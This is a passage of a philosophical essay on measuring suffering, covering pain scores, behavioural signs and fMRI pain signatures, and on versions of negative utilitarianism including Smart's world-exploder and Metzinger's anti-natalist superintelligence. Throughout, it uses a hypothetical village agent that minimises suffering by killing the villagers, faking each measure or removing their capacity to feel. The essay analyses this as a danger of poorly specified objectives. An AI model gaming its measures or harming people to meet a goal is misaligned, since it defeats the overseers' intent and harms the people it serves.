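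In *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (1982), the American physician Eric Cassell drew on his experience with patients to define suffering as severe distress associated with events that threaten the intactness of a person. He considered a person's work, relationships, past and expected future to be parts of the person, along with the body. He described a woman who controlled the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she thought it was sciatica, but needed far more once she learned that it came from a spreading cancer. Severe pain can occur without suffering in his sense, as it does for some women in childbirth.

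Cassell's definition gives the clearest reason to think the potter is still suffering. She has lost her work and perhaps her idea of who she is, partly because the agent took away the pain that would have made her pull back from the kiln. His definition would also change the village's starting figures. If the villagers found a third of their bodily pain unthreatening (sore muscles after a good day's work, for example), 8,000 of the 24,000 units would not count, and the starting total would be 32,000.

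But Cassell's definition requires distress as well as a threat, so if the agent removed all the potter's unpleasant feelings, she would stop suffering by that definition too, however much of her life she went on to lose. "Intactness" is also close to a value word, because someone has to decide which changes to a person count as damage. And a strict reading might imply that newborn babies cannot suffer, because they have little idea of their past or future. Many doctors once operated on babies as if that were true, but few people would accept it now.

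None of these accounts comes with an instrument. Cassell thought that the only way to find out whether someone is suffering is to ask.

### Asking people

American hospitals have tried to measure pain by asking patients about it. In 1995 James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, argued that doctors would treat pain better if they assessed it as carefully as the four vital signs: pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. The Veterans Health Administration took up the slogan "pain as the fifth vital sign" a few years later. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards requiring them to assess every patient's pain. Staff usually asked patients to rate it from 0 to 10.

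Collecting the number did not guarantee that anyone acted on it. *Measuring Pain as the 5th Vital Sign Does Not Improve Quality of Pain Management* (Richard Mularski and colleagues, 2006) compared 300 visits to a veterans' clinic before the policy with 300 visits after it, and found no improvement in care. Of 79 patients who reported substantial pain under the new policy, 52 per cent received no new treatment for it at that visit.

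Acting on pain scores alone could be dangerous. Hector Vila and colleagues (2005) studied a cancer hospital that had begun to base treatment on patients' pain scores. Patients became more satisfied with their pain management, but cases of dangerous over-sedation from opioids rose from 11 to 24.5 per 100,000 days of hospital care. A heavily sedated patient doesn't complain of pain, so their chart may suggest that treatment is working when they need emergency care.

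In 2012 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began basing part of its payments to hospitals on a survey of discharged patients. The survey asked how often staff had controlled their pain well and had done everything they could to help. Many doctors said this pushed them to prescribe opioids, but it is not clear that prescribing more improved the scores. Jay Lee and colleagues (2017) looked at more than 30,000 surgical patients in Michigan and found no correlation between the amount of opioids prescribed after surgery and hospitals' pain scores. Doctors might still have prescribed more because they believed it would raise the scores. Medicare's administrators said they knew of no study linking the questions to prescribing, but they removed the questions from the payment formula to relieve the perceived pressure.

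How much the wider policy contributed to the opioid epidemic is still disputed. Deaths from prescription opioids roughly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, and critics blamed the Joint Commission for part of the rise. In 2017, David Baker replied on the commission's behalf that prescriptions had been rising steadily for a decade before its standards took effect.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert et al., 2022) points to the marketing of OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Overdose deaths later grew much more slowly in five states where strict paperwork rules had discouraged Purdue from promoting the drug. The hospital standards applied across the country, so they can't explain the difference between states, although they may have raised prescribing in all of them. The two causes are hard to separate because Purdue helped to fund the Joint Commission's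 educational programmes on pain. The standards probably made some difference, but nobody has a convincing estimate of how much.

Asking patients about pain is still worthwhile, since doctors had often ignored it, but this shows that a score can improve for reasons other than relief. A patient may say "zero" because they want to go home, fear addiction or are tired of the question. An agent that minimised the villagers' answers could reward them for saying "zero" or punish them for saying anything else.

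### Watching behaviour

Some people cannot say whether they are in pain. Until the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. Many doctors thought that a baby's nervous system was too immature for real pain, or that a baby would not remember it, and they had good reason to fear that anaesthetic drugs would kill the weakest patients. The babies were given drugs that paralysed their muscles, because movement would have made surgery unsafe. A paralysed baby cannot cry, grimace or pull away, so anyone who judged pain by behaviour would have seen no sign of it.

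Jeffrey Lawson, born very prematurely in Washington in 1985, had heart surgery with only a paralysing drug and died some weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, afterwards discovered from his records that he had been given no anaesthetic, and she made this public. She said a doctor told her that nobody had ever shown that premature babies feel pain.

A 1987 trial in *The Lancet* by Kanwaljeet Anand and two colleagues helped change how doctors anaesthetise newborns. The 16 premature babies in the trial needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received a paralysing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a randomly chosen half also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline and other stress hormones during and after surgery, and more complications afterwards. Later that year the American Academy of Pediatrics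 advised doctors to give newborns anaesthesia for surgery.

Stress hormones are a proxy too. Nociception alone can raise them, without any experience, and a drug could suppress them without relieving pain. The trial was also small, with only sixteen babies. But the doctors could justify giving fentanyl without being certain what the babies felt. It improved the babies' condition, which made the main medical argument for withholding it much weaker, and the possible harm from being wrong about their pain was enormous.

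The same difficulty arises with adults who have severe brain injuries. Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016), in *Disorders of Consciousness*, warn that the bedside scales for rating pain in these patients rely on movement, and can therefore miss pain in those who can barely move. They describe a study of minimally conscious patients, who were awake and showed some signs of awareness. A painful stimulus produced no visible response, but it activated much the same brain regions as in healthy people. This brain activity does not by itself show that the patients were suffering.

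### Reading pain from the brain

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) tried to measure pain from brain activity in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. They scanned 20 healthy people while heating their forearms, and asked them to rate each stimulus. A machine-learning program then gave a weight to each tiny cube of brain within the regions that pain usually activates. The pain score is the sum of each cube's activity multiplied by its weight, and the program chose the weights so that this score best predicted the ratings.

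In 33 new people tested in a different scanner, the score correctly classified 93 per cent of the painful heat cases and 93 per cent of the harmless warmth cases. The score fell when participants received remifentanil, a strong opioid.

In another experiment, 40 people who had recently gone through a painful break-up looked at photographs of their former partner and of a close friend. The score for the former partner's photograph was above the threshold for pain in about 27 per cent of cases. But when the researchers used the score to pick which photograph was the painful one, they were right only 56 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. CU Boulder (2013), Wager's university, announced that the signature was absent in these participants, which slightly simplifies the results.

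This was a success for a measure of physical pain, but it would be disastrous if an agent treated the measure as one of suffering. The agent could bring the villagers' scores down to the level of people in no pain by removing bodily pain, while all 16,000 units of grief, fear and other distress remained.

The signature may miss even bodily pain. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* tested it on 18 separate studies, some of pain and some of negative emotion or mental effort. It missed more than a quarter of the painful cases (73 per cent sensitivity), though it rarely classed a painless task as painful (92 per cent specificity).

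The signature also mostly fails to detect relief that comes from a change in expectation. *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* (2025) reports that the score has predicted pain ratings in more than 50 groups of participants, but that in most earlier studies it did not change with what people expected to feel. Cassell's patient with the painful leg suffered more once she knew that the cause was cancer. If her score had followed the usual experimental pattern, much of that increase would not have shown up in it.

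### The dispute over the "pain matrix"

Wager's team looked for a pattern within the brain regions that respond to pain. Other researchers have treated activity in those regions, the "pain matrix", by itself as a sign of pain. People who have never felt pain offer a direct test of that idea.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned the brains of two people without working Nav1.7 and four people of similar age who could feel pain. Each received 24 sharp pricks on the back of the right hand. The two groups rated the pricks about equally intense, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The four controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the two people without working Nav1.7 felt none. Yet the scans showed normal activity in the "pain matrix" of both pain-free people, and no significant difference between the groups.

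With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Tor Wager also objected, in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, that the researchers had not isolated the brain activity that pain caused in the controls. A prick also produces touch and surprise, which both groups presumably felt, and the controls' pain was mild. Wager thought the researchers should have increased the stimulus and compared how activity rose in people who could feel the pain and in people who couldn't. He accepted that the regions might not be specific to pain, but maintained that certain patterns of activity within them are.

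Giandomenico Iannetti, one of the study's authors, is more sceptical of brain scans. He told the magazine that a brain response often, but not always, correlates with how intense a pain feels, and that this tempts people to conclude that the response reflects pain. Painful stimuli usually grab attention too, so a program trained to recognise pain might instead have learned to recognise anything that grabs attention. Wager's comparison of painful heat with gentle warmth doesn't rule this out.

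*Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2019) later tested that possibility. The study, which shared two authors with the 2016 one, compared painful laser pulses with touches, sounds and flashes that people found equally striking or intense. A program could still tell the painful stimuli from the others, so some of the information it used was specific to pain. That information was spread across the brain rather than confined to a single structure. This supports Wager's claim about patterns and Iannetti's claim about regions. It is still uncertain whether Wager's particular signature would pass such a strict test.

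The weaker measure, activity in the regions, fails as a target for an agent. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* cites an analysis of published scans in which activity in one part of the anterior cingulate cortex gave only a 12 per cent probability that the study was about pain, the same as for emotion or memory. An agent could also silence some of the regions without stopping the pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that Feinstein's patient reacted to pain normally, and at times excessively, despite his brain damage. If an agent destroyed the same tissue in the villagers, a scan of those regions would show almost no activity, but the villagers might suffer more than before.

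The dispute also weakens some of the evidence about pain in patients who can't speak. Cascella and colleagues describe a study in which newborns given a painful stimulus showed activity in 18 of the 20 brain regions that respond in adults. This and a similar finding in minimally conscious patients fit the view that both groups feel pain. But if the same regions respond in people who feel no pain, activity there can't establish what a baby or a patient is feeling. The case for giving babies anaesthesia rests on the harm that surgery without it can do and on how bad the pain would be if they do feel it, so it doesn't depend on the scans.

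### Brain measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made more progress in following one person's pain over time than in comparing different people's. *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports on two people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Each had more than 20 scanning sessions over at least half a year and continuously rated their pain during the scans. A program trained on one person's scans could track changes in that person's pain, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.65 depending on the person and the averaging period, but it failed completely on the other person. The method didn't work at all for a third volunteer, who completed only 12 sessions.

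Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, found a similar contrast using scalp electrodes. They gave 161 people brief painful laser pulses. The brain responses that varied with a person's own pain ratings appeared again a month later and in a separate group of 111 people. The responses that distinguished more sensitive people from less sensitive ones did not appear again in the separate group. Even the reliable responses explained only about 8 per cent of the moment-to-moment variation in ratings.

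Some evidence, however, suggests that comparisons between people may be possible. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025) presents a brain measure of pain sensitivity meant to work for different people. The measure also predicted how much relief they would get from treatment, though less well than it predicted their sensitivity. The village agent would need such comparisons because its objective adds one person's suffering to another's.

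For now, researchers who disagree about brain scans agree that the scans should be checked against self-report. Wager and Iannetti both served on an international task force that reported in 2017. Its report, *Brain imaging tests for chronic pain* (Davis, Flor and colleagues), concludes that only introspection and honest self-report can definitively identify pain, that scans can only ever be a proxy for it, and that courts should not use them as a "pain lie detector". Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026), in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, go as far as to say that self-report will always be the gold standard.

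### Can a better measure solve the problem?

The designer seems to have to choose between a measure of suffering precise enough to give to an agent and a definition that tracks relief. An agent can bring a precise measure, such as a pain score or a weighted sum of brain activity, to its target without relieving anyone. Defining suffering as an experience its subject wants to stop tracks relief, but it relies on the subject's own judgement.

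Requiring reports, behaviour and brain scans all to show zero may not solve the problem, because the agent can look for a way to satisfy all three. Patients' advocates and doctors have good reasons to look at several kinds of evidence, since each can catch errors in the others, but ordinary errors aren't deliberate attempts to avoid detection. Suppose the village agent can fake each measure at a cost of 5, or all three for 15. Killing everyone also brings all three to zero and costs only 10, so the agent does that. If it can't kill, it fakes the measures. If it can't do either, it removes all unpleasant feeling at a cost of 100. It never chooses the cure, because the cure leaves 2,000 units of suffering that an accurate measure would detect.

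Neuroscientists may eventually discover exactly which brain states are suffering. They would need people's honest reports to do so, just as Wager's and Lee's teams needed ratings to train their programs, but afterwards an agent could use the result without asking anyone. So the dilemma applies to the measures available now, and nobody has shown that it must always hold. The harder problem is that the discovery would rest on tests of ordinary brains and might not apply to others. Lee's program failed when it was moved from one patient to another, and an agent that can rebuild a nervous system could produce brains far stranger than either patient's.

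Relying on the subject's judgement also has problems. Newborns can't give a judgement, and an agent with access to the potter's brain could change hers. If it removed her wish for the despair to stop, she would honestly report that nothing was wrong. Whether she was right would depend on the unsettled argument between Heathwood and his critics.

Even a perfect measure of suffering would only stop the agent from faking the result. The first time the agent minimised suffering in the village, it killed all the villagers even though it had direct access to everything they felt.

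## Negative utilitarianism and the argument from painless destruction

Negative utilitarians believe that people should have much the same aim as the agent that killed the villagers, and they start from an idea that many others share.

Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain". In his view, a suffering person makes a direct appeal for help, and there is no similar call to make a person who is already doing well happier. He rejected treating pain as negative pleasure on a single scale, and denied that one person's pleasure can make up for another's pain. He proposed aiming for the least amount of avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

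Philosophers disagree about how much weight Popper meant to give to fighting suffering. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), says Popper offered it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in its *Point-by-point critique* of Ord's essay (2022), objects that Popper called the three principles the most important in humanitarian ethics and described the fight against suffering as a duty. Both accept that Popper was not a negative utilitarian.

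The urgency of relieving suffering also doesn't settle how much happiness may be given up to prevent it. Someone can agree with Popper that a patient in agony comes before a healthy person who would like a holiday, and still not know whether preventing one headache would justify cancelling a thousand holidays. Different versions of negative utilitarianism give different answers.

### Four versions of the view

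Let S be the total suffering in an outcome and H the total happiness. Ord's essay distinguishes four versions, which come to the following rules:

- **The strict view:** only suffering counts. The value of an outcome is −S.
- **The lexical view:** less suffering is always better, and happiness only breaks ties. Outcome A is better than outcome B if S is lower in A, or if S is the same in both and H is higher in A.
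- **The weighted view:** both count, but suffering counts for more. The value of an outcome is H − wS, where the weight w is greater than 1.
- **The threshold view:** some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Let E be the amount of suffering that is this bad. Outcome A is better than outcome B if E is lower in A, or if E is the same in both and H − wS is higher in A.

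"Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If w is 1, the weighted formula becomes ordinary utilitarianism, in which suffering and happiness have equal weight.

### The world-exploder

R. N. Smart aimed his 1958 note, *Negative Utilitarianism*, at the strict view. His argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler has a weapon that would kill every human being instantly and painlessly.
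2. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive are certain to suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
3. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering.
4. If minimising suffering is the only duty, the ruler must use the weapon.
5. Using the weapon would be wicked.
6. Minimising suffering is therefore not the only duty.

The second premise is very hard to deny, because one future toothache would make it true. The argument works even if life is wonderful. In *The world destruction argument*, Simon Knutsson (2019) describes a variant in which the world has become a paradise but would still contain some mild, brief suffering. He also notes that Ingemar Hedenius published a similar argument in Swedish in 1955, as an objection to Hedenius's own theory.

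There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, though, because Smart compares using the weapon only with leaving it alone. If the ruler could instead remove everyone's capacity for unpleasant feeling, that option would tie with using the weapon, as it did in the village, and the strict view would permit the killing without requiring it. This doesn't help the strict view much, since most people would think it wicked to treat killing everyone as one of two equally good options.

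Smart saw that the problem also arises with ordinary murder. On the strict view, a painless murder benefits the victim. The victim's family may grieve, but Smart replies that they should be glad for him. Murder might also frighten everyone else, but the state could deal with that by licensing it. Even a painful murder could be justified, because the pain of a man's future toothaches and illnesses will usually outweigh that of a brief stabbing.

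He thought the problem was that the strict view ignores the happiness in the lives the weapon would destroy. An obvious fix is to add happiness to the objective. Negative utilitarians have other replies, some of which would leave the objective unchanged.

### Would killing everyone minimise suffering?

Some negative utilitarians reply that killing everyone would not in practice minimise suffering. Knutsson collects many of the considerations. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which have very bad lives, and nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. If humans survived, they might one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, but they might also spread it there. Knutsson doesn't claim to know which considerations outweigh the others.

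Killing everyone would also be difficult. Knutsson thinks a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and engineering a disease to kill everyone would be extremely hard. An advanced AI might succeed, but it might then spread through space and create vast numbers of new sentient beings, who might also suffer. Negative utilitarians also have a tactical reason to respect what other people want, since they will achieve more of their aims if others are willing to work with them.

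These are good reasons for a human not to plan the end of the world. They are a much weaker defence of the theory, because Smart stipulates that the weapon works. They are weaker still for an agent like Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, which doesn't need anyone's cooperation, could look after the wild animals itself and could prevent life from returning. If people are safe only because they are useful for reducing suffering, or because an attempt to kill them might fail, they become less safe as the agent becomes more capable.

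### Forbidding the killing

Another reply is that destruction would minimise suffering but would still be wrong. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that people can give suffering priority over happiness and also hold values that forbid destroying the world, as Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld do. Wolf suggests that policy makers have no right to decide whether other people should live or die.

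Smart anticipated something like this, because Popper had listed tolerance and resistance to tyranny alongside the reduction of suffering. Smart argued that these two principles are justified by the reduction of suffering, since tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and no misery could follow the end of the world. Popper partly supports this, since he described the fight against tyranny as essentially a way of safeguarding the other two principles. Smart added that anyone who takes the reduction of suffering seriously should let it override the other principles when they conflict.

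That is a fair point against principles that people are supposed to weigh against suffering, but not against an absolute right. Someone who believes in such a right can admit that the weapon would reduce suffering and still refuse to use it.

Some utilitarians say that people get the best results by following firm rules, such as a rule against killing, instead of calculating the consequences every time. Knutsson rejects this as an answer to Smart. If killing everyone had the best results, it would still be the right act by the utilitarian's own standard, and a decision with such enormous stakes is a strong candidate for calculating the consequences.

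A real constraint does answer Smart's argument, but whoever adds it then has more than one aim. The constraint also protects people only from what it forbids. If the designer forbids the village agent to kill, the agent will remove all unpleasant feeling, as it did when it had no means of killing anyone.

Other philosophers change what the theory counts as bad. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases the theory on needs in order to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Some negative utilitarians count frustrated preferences as bad, and these can include the preference to go on living.

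### Killing people and replacing them

Knutsson's main reply is that ordinary utilitarians cannot fairly make Smart's objection, because their own theory faces a parallel one. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everybody and replace them with beings who would have slightly more well-being in total. The philosopher Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that many people rejected utilitarianism partly for this reason, but Knutsson found that philosophers had barely mentioned the argument since, while they kept repeating Smart's.

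After the cure, the village has 120,000 units of happiness and 2,000 of suffering, so an ordinary utilitarian values it at 118,000. If the agent could painlessly kill the villagers and replace them with 100 newcomers who are just as happy and never suffer, the value would rise to 120,000. An agent maximising happiness minus suffering would therefore kill 100 people to gain 2,000 units, which is half a unit per person a year.

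Some replacements appeal only to the ordinary utilitarian. If 1,000 newcomers replaced the villagers and lived as the villagers do now, with 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering a year, suffering would rise tenfold to 400,000 units and happiness to 1,200,000. Happiness minus suffering would be 800,000, far more than the cure achieves. Agents following the strict and lexical views would refuse this replacement, and so would an agent that gave suffering a weight of 3.

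An ordinary utilitarian could also approve of killing without replacement if the future contained more suffering than happiness overall. Knutsson thinks this condition may be close to true once animals are counted. He cites two specialists who rated the welfare of American farm animals from −10 to 10 and gave caged egg-laying hens −8 and −7. These are only two people's judgements, as he says, but hens are among the most numerous farm animals.

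He goes further and argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. He points out that people accept the euthanasia of an injured animal, or a police officer shooting someone who is about to commit murder. But the animal has little but suffering ahead of it, and the officer shoots an attacker. Most of the people Smart's ruler would kill threaten nobody and want to live, so these examples do little to make killing them more acceptable.

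The parallel itself is more convincing. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Gustafsson, who has written a paper against negative utilitarianism, grants that many of the common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. Still, a parallel can only show that the two theories face equally serious objections. Knutsson addresses people choosing between them, but someone who thinks both kinds of killing are wrong can reject both theories.

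### What happens when happiness counts

Ord accepts Smart's argument but doesn't rely on it. He has a separate objection to each version of negative utilitarianism, and another that he thinks applies to all of them.

He argues against the strict view by imagining a utopia, full of love and joy and free of suffering, whose people are about to lose nearly all their happiness and keep only the pleasures of muzak (bland background music) and potatoes. Since they still won't suffer, the strict view gives no reason to prevent this. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that words like "lose" make the second world sound painful, though by hypothesis everyone in it is perfectly untroubled. It suggests imagining a choice of which world to create from nothing, and says it is then unclear that choosing the second would be wrong.

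This reply may work for worlds that don't exist yet, but it is less useful in the village, where the agent acts on people who already have something to lose. The villagers would keep their happiness after losing all unpleasant feeling, but on the strict view that happiness gives the agent no reason to spare them.

Knutsson argues, more radically, that there is no positive happiness to lose. When he examines his own experiences, including what others would call the high points of his life, he finds relief and excitement but nothing he would call better than neutral. If this is true of everyone, the happiness column in the village table measures nothing valuable in itself. But many people report experiences that are better than neutral. Knutsson treats this as a disagreement about what to call positive, without insisting that they are misremembering, and admits he is unsure what more anyone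 can say.

The lexical view breaks the village tie in favour of removing all unpleasant feeling, which leaves more happiness than killing does. Ord objects that an agent following this view would give up any amount of happiness to prevent a trivial pain. In his utopia, one person pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and thinks the smell of the rose well worth it. The lexical view would require reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes to prevent that pinprick. If the village cure prevented all suffering except one pinprick, the agent would still prefer removing all unpleasant feeling, even though this would leave 40,000 fewer units of happiness.

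The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the pinprick has a victim, the person at the moment it hurts, and that pleasure at other moments may not make up for the pain. This is more plausible for torture than for a thorn prick. In the case of the rose, the person who pricks a thumb is the same person who enjoys the flower and says the pain was worth it.

With the weighted view, the answer depends on the weight:

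| Weight on suffering (w) | Curing the causes | Removing all unpleasant feeling | Ending the subjects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 118,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 80 | −40,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

The cure is the best option when suffering has a weight below 20, and removing all unpleasant feeling is best when the weight is above 20. Above 60, killing everyone is also better than the cure, but it is always worse than removing all unpleasant feeling, which leaves 80,000 more units of happiness. Removing only bodily pain is never the best option, because the cure leaves more happiness and less suffering.

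Smart's repair therefore works against the danger he had in mind. Once happiness counts, even as a tie-breaker, the agent will not leave the village empty if it can remove the villagers' capacity for suffering and keep them happy. It may still kill them if it can replace them, as the example of the newcomers shows. But the repair does not protect the capacity for suffering itself, because for an agent that adds up happiness and suffering, the only reason not to remove it is the happiness people would lose.

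In the village, that loss is 40,000 units of happiness and the cure leaves 2,000 units of suffering, so the cure and the operation are equally good if suffering counts 20 times as much as happiness. If the operation instead reduced each villager's happiness from 30 units a year to 29.5, the total loss would be 2,000 units, and the two would be equally good at a weight of 1. If the loss were any smaller, an ordinary utilitarian would prefer the operation. Jo Cameron's forgetful but cheerful life makes a small loss seem possible, though one case can't establish it. David Pearce, a negative utilitarian who wants to phase out suffering through biotechnology, would welcome this result.

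The balance also depends on who is still suffering after the cure. The 2,000 units of suffering might be spread thinly over everyone, or they might belong to five villagers whom the cure didn't help, each with 10 units a year. In that case the agent can cure the other 95 and operate only on the five. The operation would remove 10 units of happiness and 10 of suffering a year from each, so the agent will operate at any weight on suffering above 1. If it can't operate, it will kill them at any weight above 3, since each has 30 units of happiness a year and 10 of suffering.

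Ord doubts that these weights mean anything. He argues that happiness and suffering have no natural unit, so it is unclear what it means for one to count twice as much as the other. In the village example, if the unit of suffering were half the size, the cure would leave 4,000 units and the weights would balance at 10 instead of 20. In a short video, Benthamite proposes a physical unit based on comparing the happiest brain that a fixed number of particles could form with the one that suffers most. This would fix the numbers, but it doesn't explain why the two extremes should count as one unit each. Knutsson (2016), in an earlier reply to Ord, makes the better point that ordinary utilitarians have the same problem, because giving happiness and suffering equal weight also requires a common scale.

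Ord argues against the threshold view by imagining many levels of pain, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely different from the next. If each level is only finitely worse than the one below it, then a million people in agony are only finitely worse than one person with a pinprick. But some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year, can make up for a pinprick. It seems that enough happiness could then make up for the agony, which the threshold view denies. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of the view must reject a step in the argument, for example by saying that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain is infinitely worse.

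Knutsson denies that they need to say this. People can tell who is bald without believing that losing one particular hair makes someone bald, and the boundary between ordinary and unbearable pain may be vague in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the threshold view as a moral theory. But a designer who has to give an agent a number for every outcome can't leave the boundary vague, and wherever it falls, a tiny difference in pain will have enormous effects. The agent cures the villagers if the suffering left after the cure is all mild and has a low weight. But if one of them would have even an hour of pain just over the line, it removes everyone's unpleasant feelings, or at least that person's.

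Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness might have a ceiling, so that no amount of it could make up for very great suffering. A ceiling can make the outcome in the village worse. If happiness above 60,000 units adds no value, the agent doesn't count the 40,000 units the operation destroys as a loss, so it prefers the operation to the cure at any positive weight.

Ord thinks his last objection applies to every version of negative utilitarianism. People often accept some suffering for greater happiness, and this can make their lives better. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. If suffering has a weight above 2, the trade is wrong, even though everyone would gain by it. The village case is similar. If the suffering left after the cure is evenly spread, each villager has 30 units of happiness and half a unit of suffering a year, while after the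 operation each would have 20 and none. By the ordinary measure of happiness minus suffering, every villager is 9.5 units a year better off with the cure, but if the agent gives suffering a weight above 20, he denies the cure to all of them.

Knutsson replies that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or running for a bus, hardly involve suffering, and that exercise prevents suffering later. That may be true of the gym, but it doesn't address cases in which people do trade suffering for happiness and are glad they did. A negative utilitarian must either deny that these people are better off or accept that following the theory can leave everyone worse off.

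### Average suffering and the worst-off

The discussion so far has used total suffering, which falls whenever someone who suffers dies. A designer who sees this as the problem might instead use average suffering or the suffering of the worst-off person. Popper also cared about how suffering is shared. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he says that people should share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a food shortage, as equally as possible.

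The table below assumes that the cure fails completely for five villagers.

| Route | Total suffering | Average per person per year | Worst-off villager over 40 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No action | 40,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Curing the causes | 2,000 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Removing pain | 16,000 | 4 | 160 |
| Removing all unpleasant feeling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ending the subjects | 0 | undefined | nobody left |

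The average is undefined when everyone is dead, since it would be zero divided by zero. If the designer tells the agent to treat this as zero, killing everyone again scores the same as removing the capacity for pain. If the designer rules out killing everyone, the agent can still improve its score by killing selectively. After the cure, for example, the average would fall from 0.5 to zero if the five unlucky villagers died. The agent therefore has a reason to kill people who suffer more than average, but not those who suffer less, since their deaths would raise the average.

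An agent can also lower the average without helping anyone. If it added to the untreated village 100 newcomers who each suffered 2 units a year, the average would fall from 10 units to 6. The original villagers would suffer as much as before, and the yearly total would rise from 1,000 units to 1,200.

An agent that looks only at the worst-off person gives the cure no value, because it helps 95 people but leaves the worst-off villager with 400 units of suffering. Removing everyone's pain lowers that figure to 160, so the agent prefers it to the cure, even though it leaves eight times as much suffering in the village. The agent ranks removing all unpleasant feeling higher still.

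Ord mentions that philosophers who once looked only at the worst-off now also compare the next worst-off when the worst-off are tied, and so on upwards. With this change, the cure beats doing nothing, because 95 people are better off. It still loses to removing pain, because the comparison of 400 with 160 comes first. Joseph Mendola's principle, which Knutsson quotes in his 2016 reply, goes further and gives priority to the worst single moment of experience in the world. An agent following it would see no improvement in shortening such agony from a year to an hour.

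If the agent compares only living people, it can also kill whoever is worst off. Someone else then becomes the worst off, and the agent has the same reason to kill them.

### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In all these cases, the designer wrote down a bad objective. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that decides humanity should end even though nobody made that mistake. It understands people better than they understand themselves and wants what is best for them. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and its supporters usually ask people to stop having children, not to kill anyone.

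The machine starts by accepting that people value happiness. It then finds from all the available evidence that living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience. It also finds that suffering involves an urgent need for change and a loss of control, which makes it more than the opposite of happiness. People already seem to recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain matters more than making a contented person happier. The machine infers that people value reducing suffering even more than happiness, although they haven't noticed. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

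People would resist this conclusion, and Metzinger's machine attributes their resistance to what he calls existence bias, an evolved willingness to do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not staying alive is good for them. He predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on such a machine.

Metzinger uses the scenario to illustrate what could go wrong. He says it is not a prediction and gives it no probability. It involves "no value alignment problem", because the machine respects people's interests and the values they gave it. Bostrom's machine, by contrast, knows that its designers meant something else but disregards this. Asking Metzinger's machine to understand people's values better wouldn't help, because its understanding of them led it to its conclusion.

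Metzinger admits, though, that the machine's gloomy estimate of people's lives might be false. Its step from urgency to value is also doubtful because, as with Popper, people can agree that suffering is more urgent without agreeing that no happiness could make up for it. And the premise that nobody can suffer from not existing supports the machine's conclusion only if happiness counts for little or life really is bad on balance, since nobody can enjoy not existing either.

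Metzinger also says that there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, and that it only tries to make people's own values consistent. But staying alive is one of the things people value most. If they still want to live after hearing all the evidence, it is hard to see what mistake they have made. A machine that dismisses this wish as existence bias but keeps the wish to avoid suffering has chosen between their values, and it may not understand them as well as Metzinger supposes.

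Metzinger also considers another ending, Scenario 2, in which the machine helps people change how their brains work, so that pleasure outweighs pain in their lives or they leave both behind altogether. His main doubt is that wild animals would go on suffering, and even a superintelligence could probably not free them all.

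## Removing the capacity instead of the cause

Despite doubts like Metzinger's, David Pearce thinks people should try to free wild animals as well as themselves from suffering. His 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove the biological basis of suffering in all living things over the next thousand years or so. By suffering he means mental pain and everyday discontent as well as bodily pain. Pearce argues that curing the causes of suffering one by one will never end it, because people get used to better circumstances and soon feel much as they did before. Russell and Norvig's machine reasons similarly and kills everyone, but Pearce concludes that people should change how their brains work.

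### Replacing pain with smaller pleasures

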